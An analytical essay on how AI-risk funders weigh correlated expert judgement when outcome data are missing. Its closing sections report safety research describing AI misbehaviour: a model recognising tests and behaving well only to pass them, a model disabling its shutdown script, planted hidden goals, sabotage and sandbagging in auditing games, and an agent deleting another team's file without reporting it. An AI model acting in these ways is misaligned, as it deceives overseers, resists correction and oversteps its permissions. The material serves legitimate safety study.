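Kohli could calculate the correlation because there was an answer key. AI risk funders don't have one, so they have to guess ρ for their own advisers from things like shared employers and shared reading, and a wrong guess matters a great deal.

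### With and without outcome data

Suppose the prior and the donor's own analysis each have a precision of 1, and each judge has an error variance of 1. The outcome data either have a precision of 20 or don't exist. For a careful donor, who knows that the 50 judges are worth about 2.4, their weight is

with outcome data: 2.4 ÷ (1 + 1 + 20 + 2.4) ≈ 10%

without: 2.4 ÷ (1 + 1 + 2.4) ≈ 55%

A careless donor treats the same judges as independent and gives them a precision of 50:

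with outcome data: 50 ÷ (1 + 1 + 20 + 50) ≈ 69%

without: 50 ÷ (1 + 1 + 50) ≈ 96%

Now suppose the judges all rely on a mistaken assumption that makes them overrate the grant by one unit. Their average is then one unit too high, which raises the donor's estimate by one unit times the judges' weight. With these numbers, a shared error of at least one unit in either direction occurs in about 11% of cases.

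| Donor | Outcome data | Judges' weight | Rise in estimate from a shared error of 1 | Typical error the donor expects | Actual typical error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | Yes | 10% | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Careful | No | 55% | 0.55 | 0.48 | 0.48 |
| Careless | Yes | 69% | 0.69 | 0.12 | 0.45 |
| Careless | No | 96% | 0.96 | 0.14 | 0.62 |

When the outcome data disappear, the weight the careful donor gives the judges rises from 10% to 55%, even though the donor's opinion of them hasn't changed. Every remaining source gains weight by the same factor of 5.5, including the donor's own analysis, which rises from 4% to 23%. It is therefore rational to rely more on others when data are missing, and deference alone doesn't prove bias. It can even be a sign that the judges are good. If ρ were 0.2, the same 50 judges would count as 4.6 independent ones, and a careful donor without data should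 give them 70% of the weight.

This weakens some of the critics' evidence. Ford's account of a field whose members work and live together is a reason to think that ρ is high, but it doesn't show whether funders already allow for that.

The harm comes from shared error that donors underestimate and never discover. Without data, the careless donor expects to be off by about 0.14 but is off by about 0.62. The careful donor's estimate still includes more than half of the judges' shared error, but this donor knows how uncertain the estimate is and can hedge, perhaps by funding rival approaches.

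The careless donor also sees less value in outcome data, expecting it to cut the typical error only from 0.14 to 0.12, while the careful donor expects a cut from 0.48 to 0.20. The careless donor might therefore reasonably decide that a study isn't worth the money. In the same way, a community that overestimates how independent its members are will probably invest too little in finding out whether they are right.

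A careless donor who gets data can easily spot the mistake. Suppose the data are accurate and the judges' average is one unit higher. The donor expects a typical gap of 0.26 between the two. A gap of one unit or more would occur by chance less than once in 5,000 cases, so the donor has good reason to suspect that something is wrong with the judges. A donor without data can compare the judges only with the prior and the donor's own analysis. Each of those is typically off by a whole unit, so the same gap looks ordinary. The amount of disagreement among the judges won't reveal the problem either, because the shared error moves them all in the same direction.

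Feedback can help even if it is less reliable than a trial. For the careful donor, a proxy with a precision of 4.4 would cut the judges' weight from 55% to 27%. This only holds if the proxy's errors are independent of the judges' errors. If the judges chose a test because it fits their theory of AI risk, and the theory is wrong, the test's results may be wrong in the same way.

### The optimizer's curse

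A funder can also go wrong without any shared error, by choosing the proposal that looks best. Suppose 20 proposals are equally good, and the funder's score for each one includes a random, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of one unit. The scores are right on average, but the funder will pick the proposal with the largest positive error. The largest of 20 such errors averages about 1.87 units, so the funder overrates the chosen proposal by that much on average.

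Smith and Winkler named this effect the optimizer's curse in 2006 and published corrected figures in *Correction to: "The Optimizer's Curse"* (2007). With three equally good options, the chosen option falls short of its estimate by 0.85 units on average. If the true values are one unit apart, the average shortfall drops to 0.54 and the chooser picks the best option 73% of the time. At three units apart, the figures are 0.07 and 98%. The curse is therefore worst when the noise is large compared with the real differences between proposals.

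Each round produces another winner with a very high score, so a funder who never sees results appears to have a talent for finding exceptional projects. If the funder did see results, it would soon notice that winners keep falling short of their scores.

Adding judges helps, but less than a funder would expect if it treated them as independent. Suppose the 50 judges from the earlier example score all 20 proposals, and their shared error differs from one proposal to the next. The funder then overrates the winner by about 1.2 units, compared with only 0.26 units if the judges were independent.

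Luke Muehlhauser, who later answered Karnofsky on the Singularity Institute's behalf, discussed the curse in *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* (2011). He imagined Karnofsky reading a complex analysis that gave an AI risk project astronomical expected value, and concluded that some scepticism would be justified. He recommended Smith and Winkler's remedy of combining each estimate with a prior before choosing. This is again precision weighting, and it can change which proposal ranks first.

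In a discussion of *The Optimizer's Curse and Wrong-Way Reductions*, one commenter worried about comparisons between AI safety research and cash transfers to poor people, because estimates for AI safety are so much less certain. Suppose a cash programme scores 1.2 with an error variance of 0.05, and an AI grant scores 3 with an error variance of 4. With a prior of 0 and a variance of 1 for both, the adjusted scores are

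cash: 1.2 × 20 ÷ (20 + 1) ≈ 1.14

AI: 3 × 0.25 ÷ (0.25 + 1) = 0.6

The cash programme now ranks higher. But a defender of AI grants could say that the true values of these grants vary much more, with a few grants doing enormous good. If the prior variance for AI grants is 16 instead of 1, the adjusted score is 3 × 16 ÷ (16 + 4) = 2.4, and the AI grant ranks higher again. The ranking depends on how widely the true values of AI grants vary, which is hard to learn without seeing results.

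The same problem affects attempts to apply the curse to whole causes. *Are top existential risk estimates 50,000 times too high* describes a simulated researcher who ranks 100 threats to humanity and is typically wrong by a factor of 100 about each. In the median run, the researcher overestimates the top threat by a factor of 60,000. The post lists its weaknesses, including that it ignores shared errors, which would probably shrink the effect.

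A bigger problem is that the post assumes the true risks start at one in ten million, and that threats ten times as likely are ten times as rare. That leaves only about a 1 in 1,000 chance that a list of 100 threats contains even one with a true probability of 1% or more. Someone who accepts this assumption has almost ruled out a serious risk from AI before the simulation starts. The argument is a good reason to distrust high rankings that rest on rough guesses, but it doesn't reliably show how far to lower them.

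Even evaluators who have trial results must guess at some corrections. GiveWell counts only 13% of one trial's estimate of how much childhood deworming raises adult income, partly because nobody has replicated the result elsewhere, according to its 2023 *How We Plan to Approach Uncertainty in Our Cost-Effectiveness Models*. GiveWell thinks this discount makes its model more accurate but can't be sure, because it doesn't observe the true effect. The donor with outcome data of precision 20 is therefore better informed than many real donors in global health.

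### What the model leaves out

In the model, an opinion is only a number, but real judges give reasons, and a donor who checks those reasons is no longer simply deferring. A good argument could correct all the judges at once, while a persuasive bad one could mislead them all and raise ρ. Debate may not usually help, though. The post on existential risk estimates quotes the organisers of a forecasting tournament, who found that few participants changed their minds even though they could earn money by persuading others.

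The model also treats all judges as equally skilled. A single judge with an error variance of 0.25 has a precision of 4, which is more than the other 50 combined. Donors should follow the most respected people in the field if status tracks that kind of skill, but if people gain status by agreeing with their colleagues, donors who follow them are mostly counting the same opinion again. Experiments on conformity and peer review give some idea of how often each happens. Funders can increase the overlap between judges' opinions over time, because the researchers they reward for visible work may later be the judges they consult.

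Finally, the donor's own analysis may be less independent than the model assumes. A donor who learned about AI risk from the judges' essays will probably start from the same assumptions. If the donor's analysis and the judges' opinions share an error of one unit, even a careful donor's estimate rises by 0.77 units without outcome data and by 0.14 units with it.

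## The reply that demanding measurable results is itself a bias

A donor who doesn't want to depend on other people's opinions could fund only causes with outcome data. Defenders of AI risk work think this would be a mistake too, and they often cite the streetlight effect, the habit of searching where measurement is easy instead of where the answer is likely to be. The name comes from an old joke about a man who drops his keys across the road but looks for them under a streetlight because the light is better there. If the best ways to prevent deaths are hard to measure, a donor who insists on measurement will miss them and won't find out.

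### Roads, dams and many keys

Development economists had this argument about foreign aid years ago. In *Are we really assessing development impact?* (2011), Martin Ravallion, who directed the World Bank's research group, complained about the fashion for randomised trials. A trial needs some places that get a project and others that don't, with little spillover between them. Researchers can hardly arrange that for dams, trade policy or civil service reform, so the projects they can test are a "non-random subset" of what governments and donors do. Ravallion had heard of analysts turning down evaluations because they couldn't randomise. He also doubted that trials suit projects whose benefits spill over to non-participants, which are the projects governments have most reason to run.

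Ravallion wanted some "central planning" of what gets evaluated and a wider mix of methods, so he was asking for more measurement in neglected areas. Defenders of AI risk work can use his diagnosis, but his remedy doesn't help them much, because no mix of methods can measure how much one grant changes the chance of a catastrophe.

His colleague David McKenzie replied a day later in the World Bank's *In defense of single project evaluations*. McKenzie agreed that researchers tested many simple health and education projects and too few complex policies. But he doubted that trials had displaced better research, since he couldn't remember many sensible evaluations of roads or industrial policy from ten years before. If he is right, researchers lost little by turning to questions that trials could answer.

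GiveWell's *In defense of the streetlight effect*, also from 2011, went further. GiveWell had read a great deal of social science to advise donors, and found most studies too weak to learn from. It wanted researchers to stick to questions they could answer well, even if other questions mattered more. It guessed, for example, that research on cheap birth control had done more for women's equality in poor countries than research on women's equality had. It also thought the streetlight joke was misleading because the man in it has only one set of keys to find. In aid there are many keys, some in the light and some in the dark, so it makes sense to start in the light.

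A reader called Eric asked what donors should do if one problem is vastly larger than the problems with tested solutions, and gave pandemics and climate change as examples. Karnofsky, replying for GiveWell, accepted that some work is important enough to do even if nobody can evaluate it. But he also agreed with Eric that few things are ten times worse than malaria, AIDS or extreme poverty.

People who worry about AI think they have found one of those few things. If AI could kill everyone, reducing that risk is worth more than all other projects put together, however many of them have measurable results. GiveWell's defence therefore works well against Ravallion's examples of roads and dams, but poorly against someone who already believes that the risk from AI is large.

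### The charge that donors chose bed nets because they could count them

By 2015 writers were making the same complaint about effective altruism. In The Week's *Can Effective Altruism really change the world?*, Pascal-Emmanuel Gobry credited the writer and statistician Leah Libresco with noticing that the movement had a measurement problem. Gobry wrote that effective altruism mostly amounted to bed nets, because it measured whatever was immediately visible. He still called the movement very welcome, and Libresco, now Leah Libresco Sargeant, considers herself an effective altruist, according to Plough's *Phil Christman and Leah Libresco Sargeant on Effective Altruism* (2023).

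Gobry's main example was International Justice Mission, a Christian charity that works with local communities to make police and other institutions less corrupt. Its founder, Gary Haugen, argues that poor countries can't escape poverty without such reform. Gobry didn't know whether Haugen was right. But if he was, and every donor were an effective altruist, they would buy "zillions of bed nets" and never learn what they had missed. Similarly, a single donation to medical research probably makes no difference, yet Gobry thought that the research as a whole had saved more lives in the past century than anything else. *Is Our Focus on Measurement Limiting Our Impact?*, a post on effective altruism's main forum, makes the same argument by comparing bed nets with a health system.

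The charge was already out of date as a description of the whole movement. Open Philanthropy's staff were looking for something better than bed nets in science and policy. They kept looking for years, so their search is a rough test of how much donors had missed by favoring measurable results.

Alexander Berger, then Open Philanthropy's co-chief executive and head of its global health work, described the results in an interview with 80,000 Hours (Wiblin and Harris (2021), *Alexander Berger on improving global health and wellbeing*). Simply moving money from a rich country to the world's poorest people multiplies the good it does by about 100. Open Philanthropy had hoped that science and policy work in the United States would do better, but the multiplier for that work was probably closer to 10 than to 1,000. Bed nets are even harder to beat, at about ten times the value of cash. When the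 team aimed science and advocacy at poor countries, it found a few causes in the same range as bed nets, but none that was ten times better and could absorb a lot of money.

In global poverty, then, looking for measurable results seems to have led to some very good options. The test has limits, because Open Philanthropy's figures for science and policy also rested on a good deal of judgement. It also compared ways of helping people alive now, so it can't show whether preventing extinction is a better use of money.

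### Acting before anyone can see the result

Kaufman's 2015 talk asked how AI safety researchers could know whether they were making progress. The next year, *On ‘Why Global Poverty?’ and Arguments from Unobservable Impacts* replied that this conflates two questions: whether people can observe the effects of their work and correct course, and whether they can have good grounds for confidence without observing those effects. It conceded that people working on existential risk mostly can't observe the effects and correct course, but argued that people can sometimes have good grounds for confidence anyway, because they can reach true beliefs by reasoning.

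The post pointed out that everyone who starts something has to choose a plan before seeing it work. The founders of the Against Malaria Foundation chose bed nets from many options before they had seen their own plan work. The post also described a hypothetical dictatorship that locks effective altruists underground, gives them a small income to donate and never lets them learn what their donations did. They would still think, correctly, that some charities were better bets than others.

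These examples show that a choice can be rational without feedback. But the founders could draw on trials of bed nets that researchers had already run in several African countries. The prisoners could also draw on what they had learned before their arrest, including which kinds of charity had worked. Someone choosing between AI safety projects has no earlier catastrophes, averted or otherwise, to learn from.

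In the post's best-known example, a driver on an empty road sees a man with a flat tyre and knows exactly how to change it. Further along, someone is lying motionless on the ground. The driver has no medical training and no phone signal, and an ambulance would take hours. Hardly anyone would choose to change the tyre just because they know how.

It is easy to see why with some invented numbers. Suppose that saving the stranger's life is worth 1,000 times as much as changing the tyre, and that the driver is 95% sure of managing the tyre. Going to the stranger is the better choice if it has more than about a 0.1% chance of saving them:

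0.95 ÷ 1,000 ≈ 0.1%

This is the defenders' case in miniature.

The answer changes if the driver might make things worse, perhaps by moving someone with a broken neck. A driver with a 5% chance of saving the stranger and a 6% chance of killing them should change the tyre, however much a life is worth. Higher stakes don't justify a plan that does more harm than good on average. Karnofsky has remarked that the odds for a single AI project may be barely better than even. This is therefore a more serious problem for the defenders than the lack of measurement.

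Unlike AI safety researchers, the driver can soon get an answer, because a short walk will show whether the stranger is breathing. The post said that the person might be fine, and that a driver who stayed with the tyre would never know. So the story is a particularly good argument for going to look. The post reached nearly the same conclusion, suggesting that the best cause might be research into how anyone could reduce existential risk. Kaufman moved towards a similar view in 2022.

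### Open Philanthropy's case for hits

Karnofsky, who had defended the streetlight in 2011, made the best-known case for leaving it five years later. *Hits-based giving* (Karnofsky, 2016) described a policy of funding many projects that will probably fail, in the hope that a few large successes pay for the rest. Open Philanthropy was willing to back work that was more than 90% likely to fail. It saw no difference in value between spending $1 million to prevent exactly 500 deaths and spending $1 million on a 10% chance of preventing 5,000, because

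0.1 × 5,000 = 500

Karnofsky gave three reasons to expect the riskier kind of grant to be the better choice quite often. Philanthropists can take risks that politicians and companies can't, because they don't have to please voters or make a profit. Venture capitalists already make money from risky bets. And some of the most important gifts in history were long shots. The Rockefeller Foundation funded crop research that many people credit with starting the Green Revolution and saving over a billion people from starvation. Katharine McCormick alone funded crucial early research on the contraceptive pill, when it was too controversial for most funders.

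Open Philanthropy argued that a funder looking for rare but very large successes can't demand strong evidence before funding a project. Good evidence usually takes years of well-funded work to produce, so it tends to exist in areas other donors already support. Some work, such as trying to change policy, is also hard to test in a way that predicts whether it will succeed.

Open Philanthropy wouldn't defer to expert consensus either, though it wanted to know what experts thought and would take it as a bad sign if none of them agreed. Karnofsky had a personal reason to be wary of consensus, which he explained later in 2016 in Open Philanthropy's *Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind*. He used to treat the lack of expert support for the Singularity Institute as a sign that experts had strong arguments against it. Then the philosopher Nick Bostrom made a similar case in *Superintelligence*.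 Karnofsky would have expected AI researchers to ignore or pan the book, but it got a lot of positive attention, and he didn't find the criticisms compelling. He concluded that the experts had mostly not thought about the question, and that no established field was expert in it.

That is a good reason to give less weight to experts' silence in 2012, but not to ignore experts in general. It also applies much less now that many AI researchers have studied the risk.

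#### The danger of fooling oneself

Karnofsky was unusually open in *Hits-based giving* about how the policy could go wrong. He lived with friends who shared his interest in effective altruism, and many staff were friends with their advisers and grantees. When a grant involves friendships, he wrote, "there's a greatly elevated risk that we aren't being objective." He accepted that this would be a major problem for a funder that wanted the best-supported grants. But if a few projects do most of the good, a funder that refuses to hear about them from friends could lose most of its impact.

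As safeguards, Open Philanthropy required staff to tell decision-makers about their connections, look for the best counterarguments and get the views of colleagues who had no ties to the grantee. It also expected key staff to understand the main issues themselves where practical, without relying on friends' judgement. Karnofsky distinguished this approach from arrogance, in which people are certain they are right, jump to conclusions and may think their goal excuses lying or coercion. He wanted staff to be open about their doubts, study the case against their own ideas and keep to ordinary ethics.

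Even so, Karnofsky expected outsiders to see speculation, thin evidence and "self-reinforcing intellectual bubbles" in a good hits-based funder. If he was right, the close friendships that Ford described in 2025 are weak evidence that AI risk funders are making bad grants. They aren't evidence of good grants either, because a funder stuck in a bubble would look much the same. Such a funder could also use his argument to dismiss outside criticism, so it needs another way to discover its mistakes more than most funders do. Karnofsky didn't ask everyone to take the policy on trust, and he told individual donors that Open Philanthropy's write-ups, unlike GiveWell's, wouldn't always give them enough reason to believe it.

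#### Whether anyone can recognise a hit

Karnofsky noted that his list of hits might suffer from survivorship bias, since people remember successes and forget failures. He thought this wasn't the full explanation, because the successes came from a fairly small number of prominent philanthropists. But the examples also had results that people could see. Once the crop research and contraceptive research had worked, farmers could weigh the harvest and doctors could count pregnancies.

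He used birth control as an example of research in the light in 2011 and of a bold bet in the dark in 2016. Both descriptions are fair, because the pill was a long shot whose success was easy to check afterwards. AI risk work is also a long shot, but its results may stay hard to check even if it succeeds.

This matters because a funder who can recognise hits can find out whether the policy is working. If each grant really has a 10% chance of a hit, the chance of getting none in 44 independent grants is

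0.9⁴⁴ ≈ 1%

A funder with 44 failed grants in a row should therefore suspect that each grant's chance of success was below 10%. If the funder couldn't tell successes from failures, it could make thousands of grants without learning this.

Coefficient Giving, Open Philanthropy's successor, still uses the policy. Its *Hits-Based Giving* names three of the organization's successes: a protein-design laboratory whose leader won a Nobel Prize in 2024, a movement to build more housing, and campaigns to get hens out of cages. It also names disappointments, including work on gene drives (genetic changes designed to spread through mosquito populations) that hasn't yet saved anyone from malaria, and a mostly unsuccessful push for pandemic funding. Neither list includes a grant to reduce AI risk. Coefficient Giving now tries to fund only grantees with clear goals and visible outputs, and turns down projects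 if it isn't sure what success would look like. That makes it easier to spot a project that has failed to meet its own goals, but not one whose failure is hidden.

The comparison with venture capital is also weak because a shareholder in a failed company loses only the stake, even if the company did a lot of damage. A discussion of *High-risk high-reward philanthropy* includes the objection that a failed grant can do active harm, for example by intensifying competition between AI companies. People sometimes compare hits-based giving to prospecting for gold, but that comparison also leaves out the possibility of harm.

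Later in 2016, Karnofsky's *Three Key Issues I’ve Changed My Mind About* offered some broader evidence that people can do good without much feedback. He had once been pessimistic about any project where people couldn't try something, see how it went and adjust, but history had made him more hopeful. Bell Labs, for example, produced great inventions with little competition or accountability. The philosopher Jeremy Bentham, who died in 1832, used simple arguments to reach conclusions that many people found repugnant, including that slavery should end and that homosexual acts shouldn't be crimes.

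Bentham is a better example for the defenders than Bell Labs, because he shows that careful reasoning can beat the opinion of the day, while engineers at Bell Labs could at least test whether a device worked. But AI safety depends on facts about machines as well as on moral argument, and Bentham's record is weak evidence of how often people get such facts right by reasoning alone. Karnofsky didn't think he had settled the matter. He still believed that effective altruists gave feedback too little weight, and he had sympathy for people who held his old view.

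### What feedback is worth

Berger thought that feedback might be worth much more than people assume. His example was campaigns against cages for hens. Once funders saw the first campaigns win, they increased funding for them more than tenfold, and he credited this with a large part of what the farm animal movement had achieved in a decade. Without seeing those victories, funders wouldn't have known what to expand.

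A simple example shows how large the effect can be. Suppose a funder has $10 million a year for ten years and ten tactics to choose from. Only one of them works, and it does 10 units of good per $1 million. A funder who never sees results might give each tactic $1 million a year:

10 years × 10 units = 100 units

A funder who sees the results after one year can put everything into the tactic that works:

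10 + (9 years × 100 units) = 910 units

With feedback, the same money achieves about nine times as much. The gain would be smaller if more of the tactics worked or if the best one could not use all the money. Even so, a donor who compares two causes by the value of a first grant can miss most of the advantage of the one with feedback.

Berger also valued being able to notice failure. Open Philanthropy had made a large bet on criminal justice reform in the United States. If the prison population had grown after five years, that would have raised questions about the grants, though it wouldn't have proved that they failed. He liked the idea that donors to global health could look back at the end and plausibly say they had made a difference.

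In 2021 he also complained that the colleagues who funded work on the long-run future were well under budget because they didn't know where to put the money. That is no longer true of AI risk work, given how much Coefficient Giving now spends on it. His point about feedback holds up better, although he never thought that work on the long-run future had no feedback at all. Funders could see whether researchers were making intellectual progress and whether organisations could hire. He was enthusiastic about practical safety work on existing AI systems, but much less keen on plans that require humanity to get something right the first time, saying "I think we're pretty doomed if that's how it's going to be."

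That remark is a reason to prefer problems that allow second attempts, but it isn't evidence that AI is one of them. If humanity does get only one attempt, the defenders would say that attempt deserves a great deal of preparation.

In 2025 an advocate for farm animals gave another reason to care about measurement. Charities that help people can put some of those people in charge, or at least ask them what they need. Chickens can't join a board or complain about a campaign, so measured results matter more for holding their advocates accountable. Without measured results, funders have little to go on except their opinions of one another. Part of this argument applies to AI risk. Future generations can't complain about how others try to protect them, and people alive today can complain but can't tell whether the protection is working.

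This is an argument for wanting measurement more, but it comes from a field where measurement is possible, so it doesn't help a donor decide what to do about a problem where results can't be measured.

### How far to discount an unchecked estimate

The streetlight argument shows that the best cause may be one that nobody can measure, but it doesn't show which one. Ravallion's trade reforms, Haugen's honest police forces and better health systems are all hard to measure, as is AI safety. The argument gives no reason to trust a particular community's choice among them. The forum post *Feedback from where* describes how badly such choices can go even when well-meaning people have plenty of feedback, if they are tracking other people's opinions and decisions.

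Much of the disagreement comes down to how far a donor should mark down an estimate that nobody has checked. Suppose a donor has $1 million and can either prevent 500 deaths for certain or fund a speculative project. The project's backers give it a 10% chance of preventing 20,000 deaths, so its expected value is

0.1 × 20,000 = 2,000 deaths prevented

If the backers' estimate is right, the speculative project is four times better. If they are too optimistic and the true chance is 5%, it prevents 1,000 deaths on average and is still the better option. At 2.5% the two options are equal, and at 1% the speculative project prevents only 200 deaths on average and is worse. The donor's choice therefore depends on whether the backers' estimate is more than four times the true chance.

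A donor who insists on measured results in effect values every unmeasured project at zero. Defenders are right to call that a bias, because a project can be valuable even if nobody can measure its results. But taking the 2,000 at face value is also a mistake. The optimizer's curse is one reason to expect the most impressive estimates to be too high. Coefficient Giving suspects that its own models and intuitions are optimistic more often than pessimistic, and considers this a practical reason to favour lower-risk grants.

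With AI, the numbers are larger and the direction of the effect is also in doubt. The imagined AI grant from earlier was worth 800,000 lives in expectation, against 2,500 for the Ituri nets. A donor would have to mark it down by a factor of more than 320 before the nets won, which sounds like an absurd amount of doubt. Now suppose that the grant might raise the risk by as much as it was meant to lower it. If p is the chance that it helps, its expected value is

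800,000 × [p − (1 − p)]

| Odds that the grant helps or harms | True size of the effect, compared with the estimate | Expected lives saved | Better than the nets? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certain to help | Same | 800,000 | Yes |
| 60 to 40 | Same | 160,000 | Yes |
| 51 to 49 | Same | 16,000 | Yes |
| 51 to 49 | One tenth | 1,600 | No |
| 50.1 to 49.9 | Same | 1,600 | No |

Even with a 51% chance of helping and a 49% chance of doing harm, the grant is more than six times better than the nets, which supports the defenders. But the two options tie when the chance of helping is about 50.16%, and nobody can tell 50.1% from 51% by introspection. Thinking of one more way the grant might backfire could lower a donor's estimate from 51% to 50.1%.

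Donors in other fields can compare past estimates with results to learn how much to lower new ones. If a funder's past projects delivered a quarter of what it expected, it can divide the next estimate by four. In AI risk, the people who produce the estimate usually have to guess the correction too, and the same optimism may make the estimate too high and the correction too small.

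## Proposals to make safety research answer to tests

Some researchers test their methods on present-day AI systems, using tasks where failure would be clear, and drop methods that don't work, even ones their colleagues admire. They think this gives them useful feedback without waiting for a catastrophe or guessing how much to discount an estimate. Others object that it draws people towards problems that are easy to test and away from the ones that matter most.

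### Google DeepMind's change of course

The mechanistic interpretability team at Google DeepMind once aimed to fully reverse-engineer neural networks. In late 2025 it announced that it had given up this goal to work on narrower problems with clearer tests. Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* explains the decision and openly discusses wasted effort.

The team had spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders, which break a model's internal activity into many features, only a few of them active at once, in the hope that people can interpret each one. The team judged these tools mainly by how accurately a small number of active features could reconstruct the original activity. Better designs kept improving this score, but a perfect score was unrealistic, and nobody knew how small the error had to be for the tools to be useful. The team could therefore report progress for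 months without learning whether the approach would work.

The team learned more by testing sparse autoencoders on practical tasks. It had predicted, for example, that a detector built from their features would handle unfamiliar data better than an ordinary detector, but this turned out to be mostly false. Sparse autoencoders also did poorly at making models forget things, though they were good at finding things the team hadn't expected, such as internal signals of whether a model knows facts about a particular person. The team concluded that the field should put less effort into sparse autoencoders, and it doubts it could have reached this conclusion with any confidence without the tests.

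The retreat that Ford reported was therefore partly a response to disappointing test results, which makes it stronger evidence against the view that prestige alone directs research. It also somewhat supports the milder charge that the field learns slowly. A commenter on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, who had doubted mechanistic interpretability for years, called the outcome "entirely foreseeable" and blamed the approach's long dominance partly on a "genius worship culture".

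#### Choosing a proxy task

The team now begins with what it calls a North Star, a stepping stone towards advanced AI going well. One example is stopping future models from behaving differently when people test them. Nobody can study future models yet, so the team chooses a proxy task, which is a similar problem in a current model with a result it can measure. Researchers ask whether success on the task would convince them that they were closer to the North Star. If not, they look for another task.

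Google DeepMind illustrates this with Anthropic's work on its model Claude Sonnet 4.5. When Anthropic ran its existing alignment tests on the model, the rate of bad behaviour unexpectedly dropped to 0%, because the model had become much better at recognising tests and was behaving well to pass them. Anthropic's researchers then weakened the model's internal signal that it was being tested, and the rate rose to about 8%. They had found the signal by comparing the model's internal activity on a single pair of prompts. Sparse autoencoders did no better, despite years of work on them. Weakening the signal might have caused some of the bad behaviour, although Google DeepMind doubts it.

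A test can also show that researchers were too alarmed. In one experiment, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that would have shut it down before it finished a set of maths problems. This looked like self-preservation. The team read the model's written reasoning and suspected it was only confused about which instruction to prioritise. When they told it that shutdown took priority over everything else, it always complied. Another group found that some OpenAI models still occasionally resisted after the same clarification, so confusion may not explain every case.

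When a project starts from curiosity, without a proxy task, the team sets a time limit, ideally two weeks, after which researchers should look for a task that would confirm what they think they have found. A group at Anthropic led by Jack Lindsey is less strict. It began one project with the question "What is the Assistant?" and spent a month or two on it before finding anything that could be tested. Google DeepMind accepts that requiring a proxy task at the start might have ended that project. It thinks Lindsey's group can work this way because the group has excellent research taste (good judgement about which questions and methods are worth pursuing) and early access to new models.

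Proxy tasks still require taste, because someone has to decide which task resembles the future problem, and a poor choice can go unnoticed. Google DeepMind gives the example of a lie detector that catches a model only when it writes "I should lie now". The detector would get a perfect score on a badly designed test but miss any model that lied more carefully.

### Tests with a planted answer

If researchers search an ordinary model for a hidden goal and find nothing, they can't tell whether they missed it or there was nothing to find. They can avoid this problem by having one team train a hidden goal into a model and asking others to find it.

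In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks and colleagues tested whether investigators could find a chatbot's hidden goal. AI companies often train chatbots with a reward model, a second AI system that scores answers in place of a human judge. These scores can be biased in odd ways. The researchers wrote fictional documents describing 52 such biases, including higher scores for recipes that contain chocolate, and trained a chatbot to exploit them and to hide that it was doing so. Four teams then investigated the chatbot without knowing its goal. The three teams with access to its internal workings and training data found the goal, but the fourth, which could only converse with the chatbot, did not.

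Google DeepMind admired the study but thought the test was too easy in one respect. The training data contained documents that were obviously suspicious to anyone who found them, so some of the successful methods amounted to a clever text search. A company whose model had picked up a hidden goal by accident probably wouldn't have documents describing it.

Human teams can also play the game only once, because afterwards they know the answer. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (2025) describes an AI agent that can play it repeatedly. The agent found the goal in 13% of attempts and often failed because it stuck to an early guess. When the researchers ran many agents in parallel and pooled their findings, the success rate rose to 42%. Both figures may be too high, since the researchers had used the same game to develop the agent.

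A technique that reveals a hidden goal in one model may fail on a near-copy. In *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025) planted the hidden goal from the original study in a different model. Two prompting techniques that had revealed the goal in the original study failed almost completely on the new model.

#### Larger tests in 2026

In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 test models by planting 14 behaviours, each in four different ways. The behaviours include flattering users, opposing AI regulation and being secretly loyal to a country. An AI agent investigated each model and made ten guesses about what was wrong with it. At least one guess was right in 35.5% of runs when the agent could only chat with the model, and in 58.0% with the best additional tool.

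AuditBench also showed that one proxy can fail to predict another. Some tools did well when the researchers tested them separately but didn't help the agent in a full investigation, so anyone who had run only the separate tests would have improved the wrong tools. The agent might not use a tool enough, or might fail to pick out the useful evidence in the tool's output.

The results depended heavily on how the researchers had planted the behaviour. With one training method, the best tool brought the success rate to 86.6%, but with the hardest method it helped little. Nobody knows which method, if any, resembles the way a harmful goal would arise by accident. All 56 models had a planted behaviour, so the benchmark can't measure how often the agent would wrongly flag a harmless model.

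Two other studies did include harmless models. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) trained three models to sabotage work at Anthropic and mixed them with two benign ones. Bowman, who plays a similar role in Anthropic's real audits, reviewed the results of an automated audit and identified all five correctly within two hours. Random guessing would do that about 3% of the time. The automated auditor alone flagged only one of the three saboteurs. None of the saboteurs had been trained to hide what it was doing, so this was a basic test that a useful audit ought to pass. In a harder game, described in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), a team looking for models that concealed their abilities classified only one of five correctly, and two of five after it could use more methods.

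Suppose that a company thinks there is a 10% chance that its new model has a hidden goal. Its audit would catch such a goal 58% of the time, the best AuditBench result, and never raises a false alarm. If the audit finds nothing, the chance of a hidden goal falls to

(0.1 × 0.42) ÷ (0.1 × 0.42 + 0.9) ≈ 4.5%

But if the audit catches only 10% of goals that arise by accident, the chance falls to

(0.1 × 0.9) ÷ (0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9) ≈ 9.1%

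The company has measured the 58% but can only guess how close it is to the true figure. Testing an auditing method on planted answers is still much better than asking colleagues whether it looks promising, because the test can prove that the method fails on an easy case, which is enough to reject it.

### Testing the premises of the risk argument

Researchers can also test some of the assumptions behind AI risk work, such as the assumption that AI models will help untrained people carry out dangerous laboratory work. Hong and colleagues (2026) ran a randomised trial, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, with 153 novices in a real laboratory. Some had help from AI models and the rest had only the internet. Of those with AI, 5.2% completed a core set of tasks, compared with 6.6% of those without, and the difference was not significant.

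This is the same kind of evidence that supports bed nets, and it went against what many people in the field feared. But so few people finished that the trial could have missed a substantial effect. By the formula used earlier for the bed-net trial, groups of about 76 people would have an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if AI raised the completion rate from 6.6% to about 22%. The trial also used models from mid-2025, and AI has improved a lot since then. A trial like this needs repeating with newer models, and the result may be out of date by publication.

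Another assumption is that AI agents will pursue goals that people didn't intend. A mild version of this is reward hacking, in which an agent gets a high score by cheating instead of doing the job. The AI security company Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026. It reports how often 20 models cheat, averaged over 25 scenarios. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, describes an agent asked to free up space in shared file storage. The agent deleted a very large file that another team was using, then finished without reporting the deletion.

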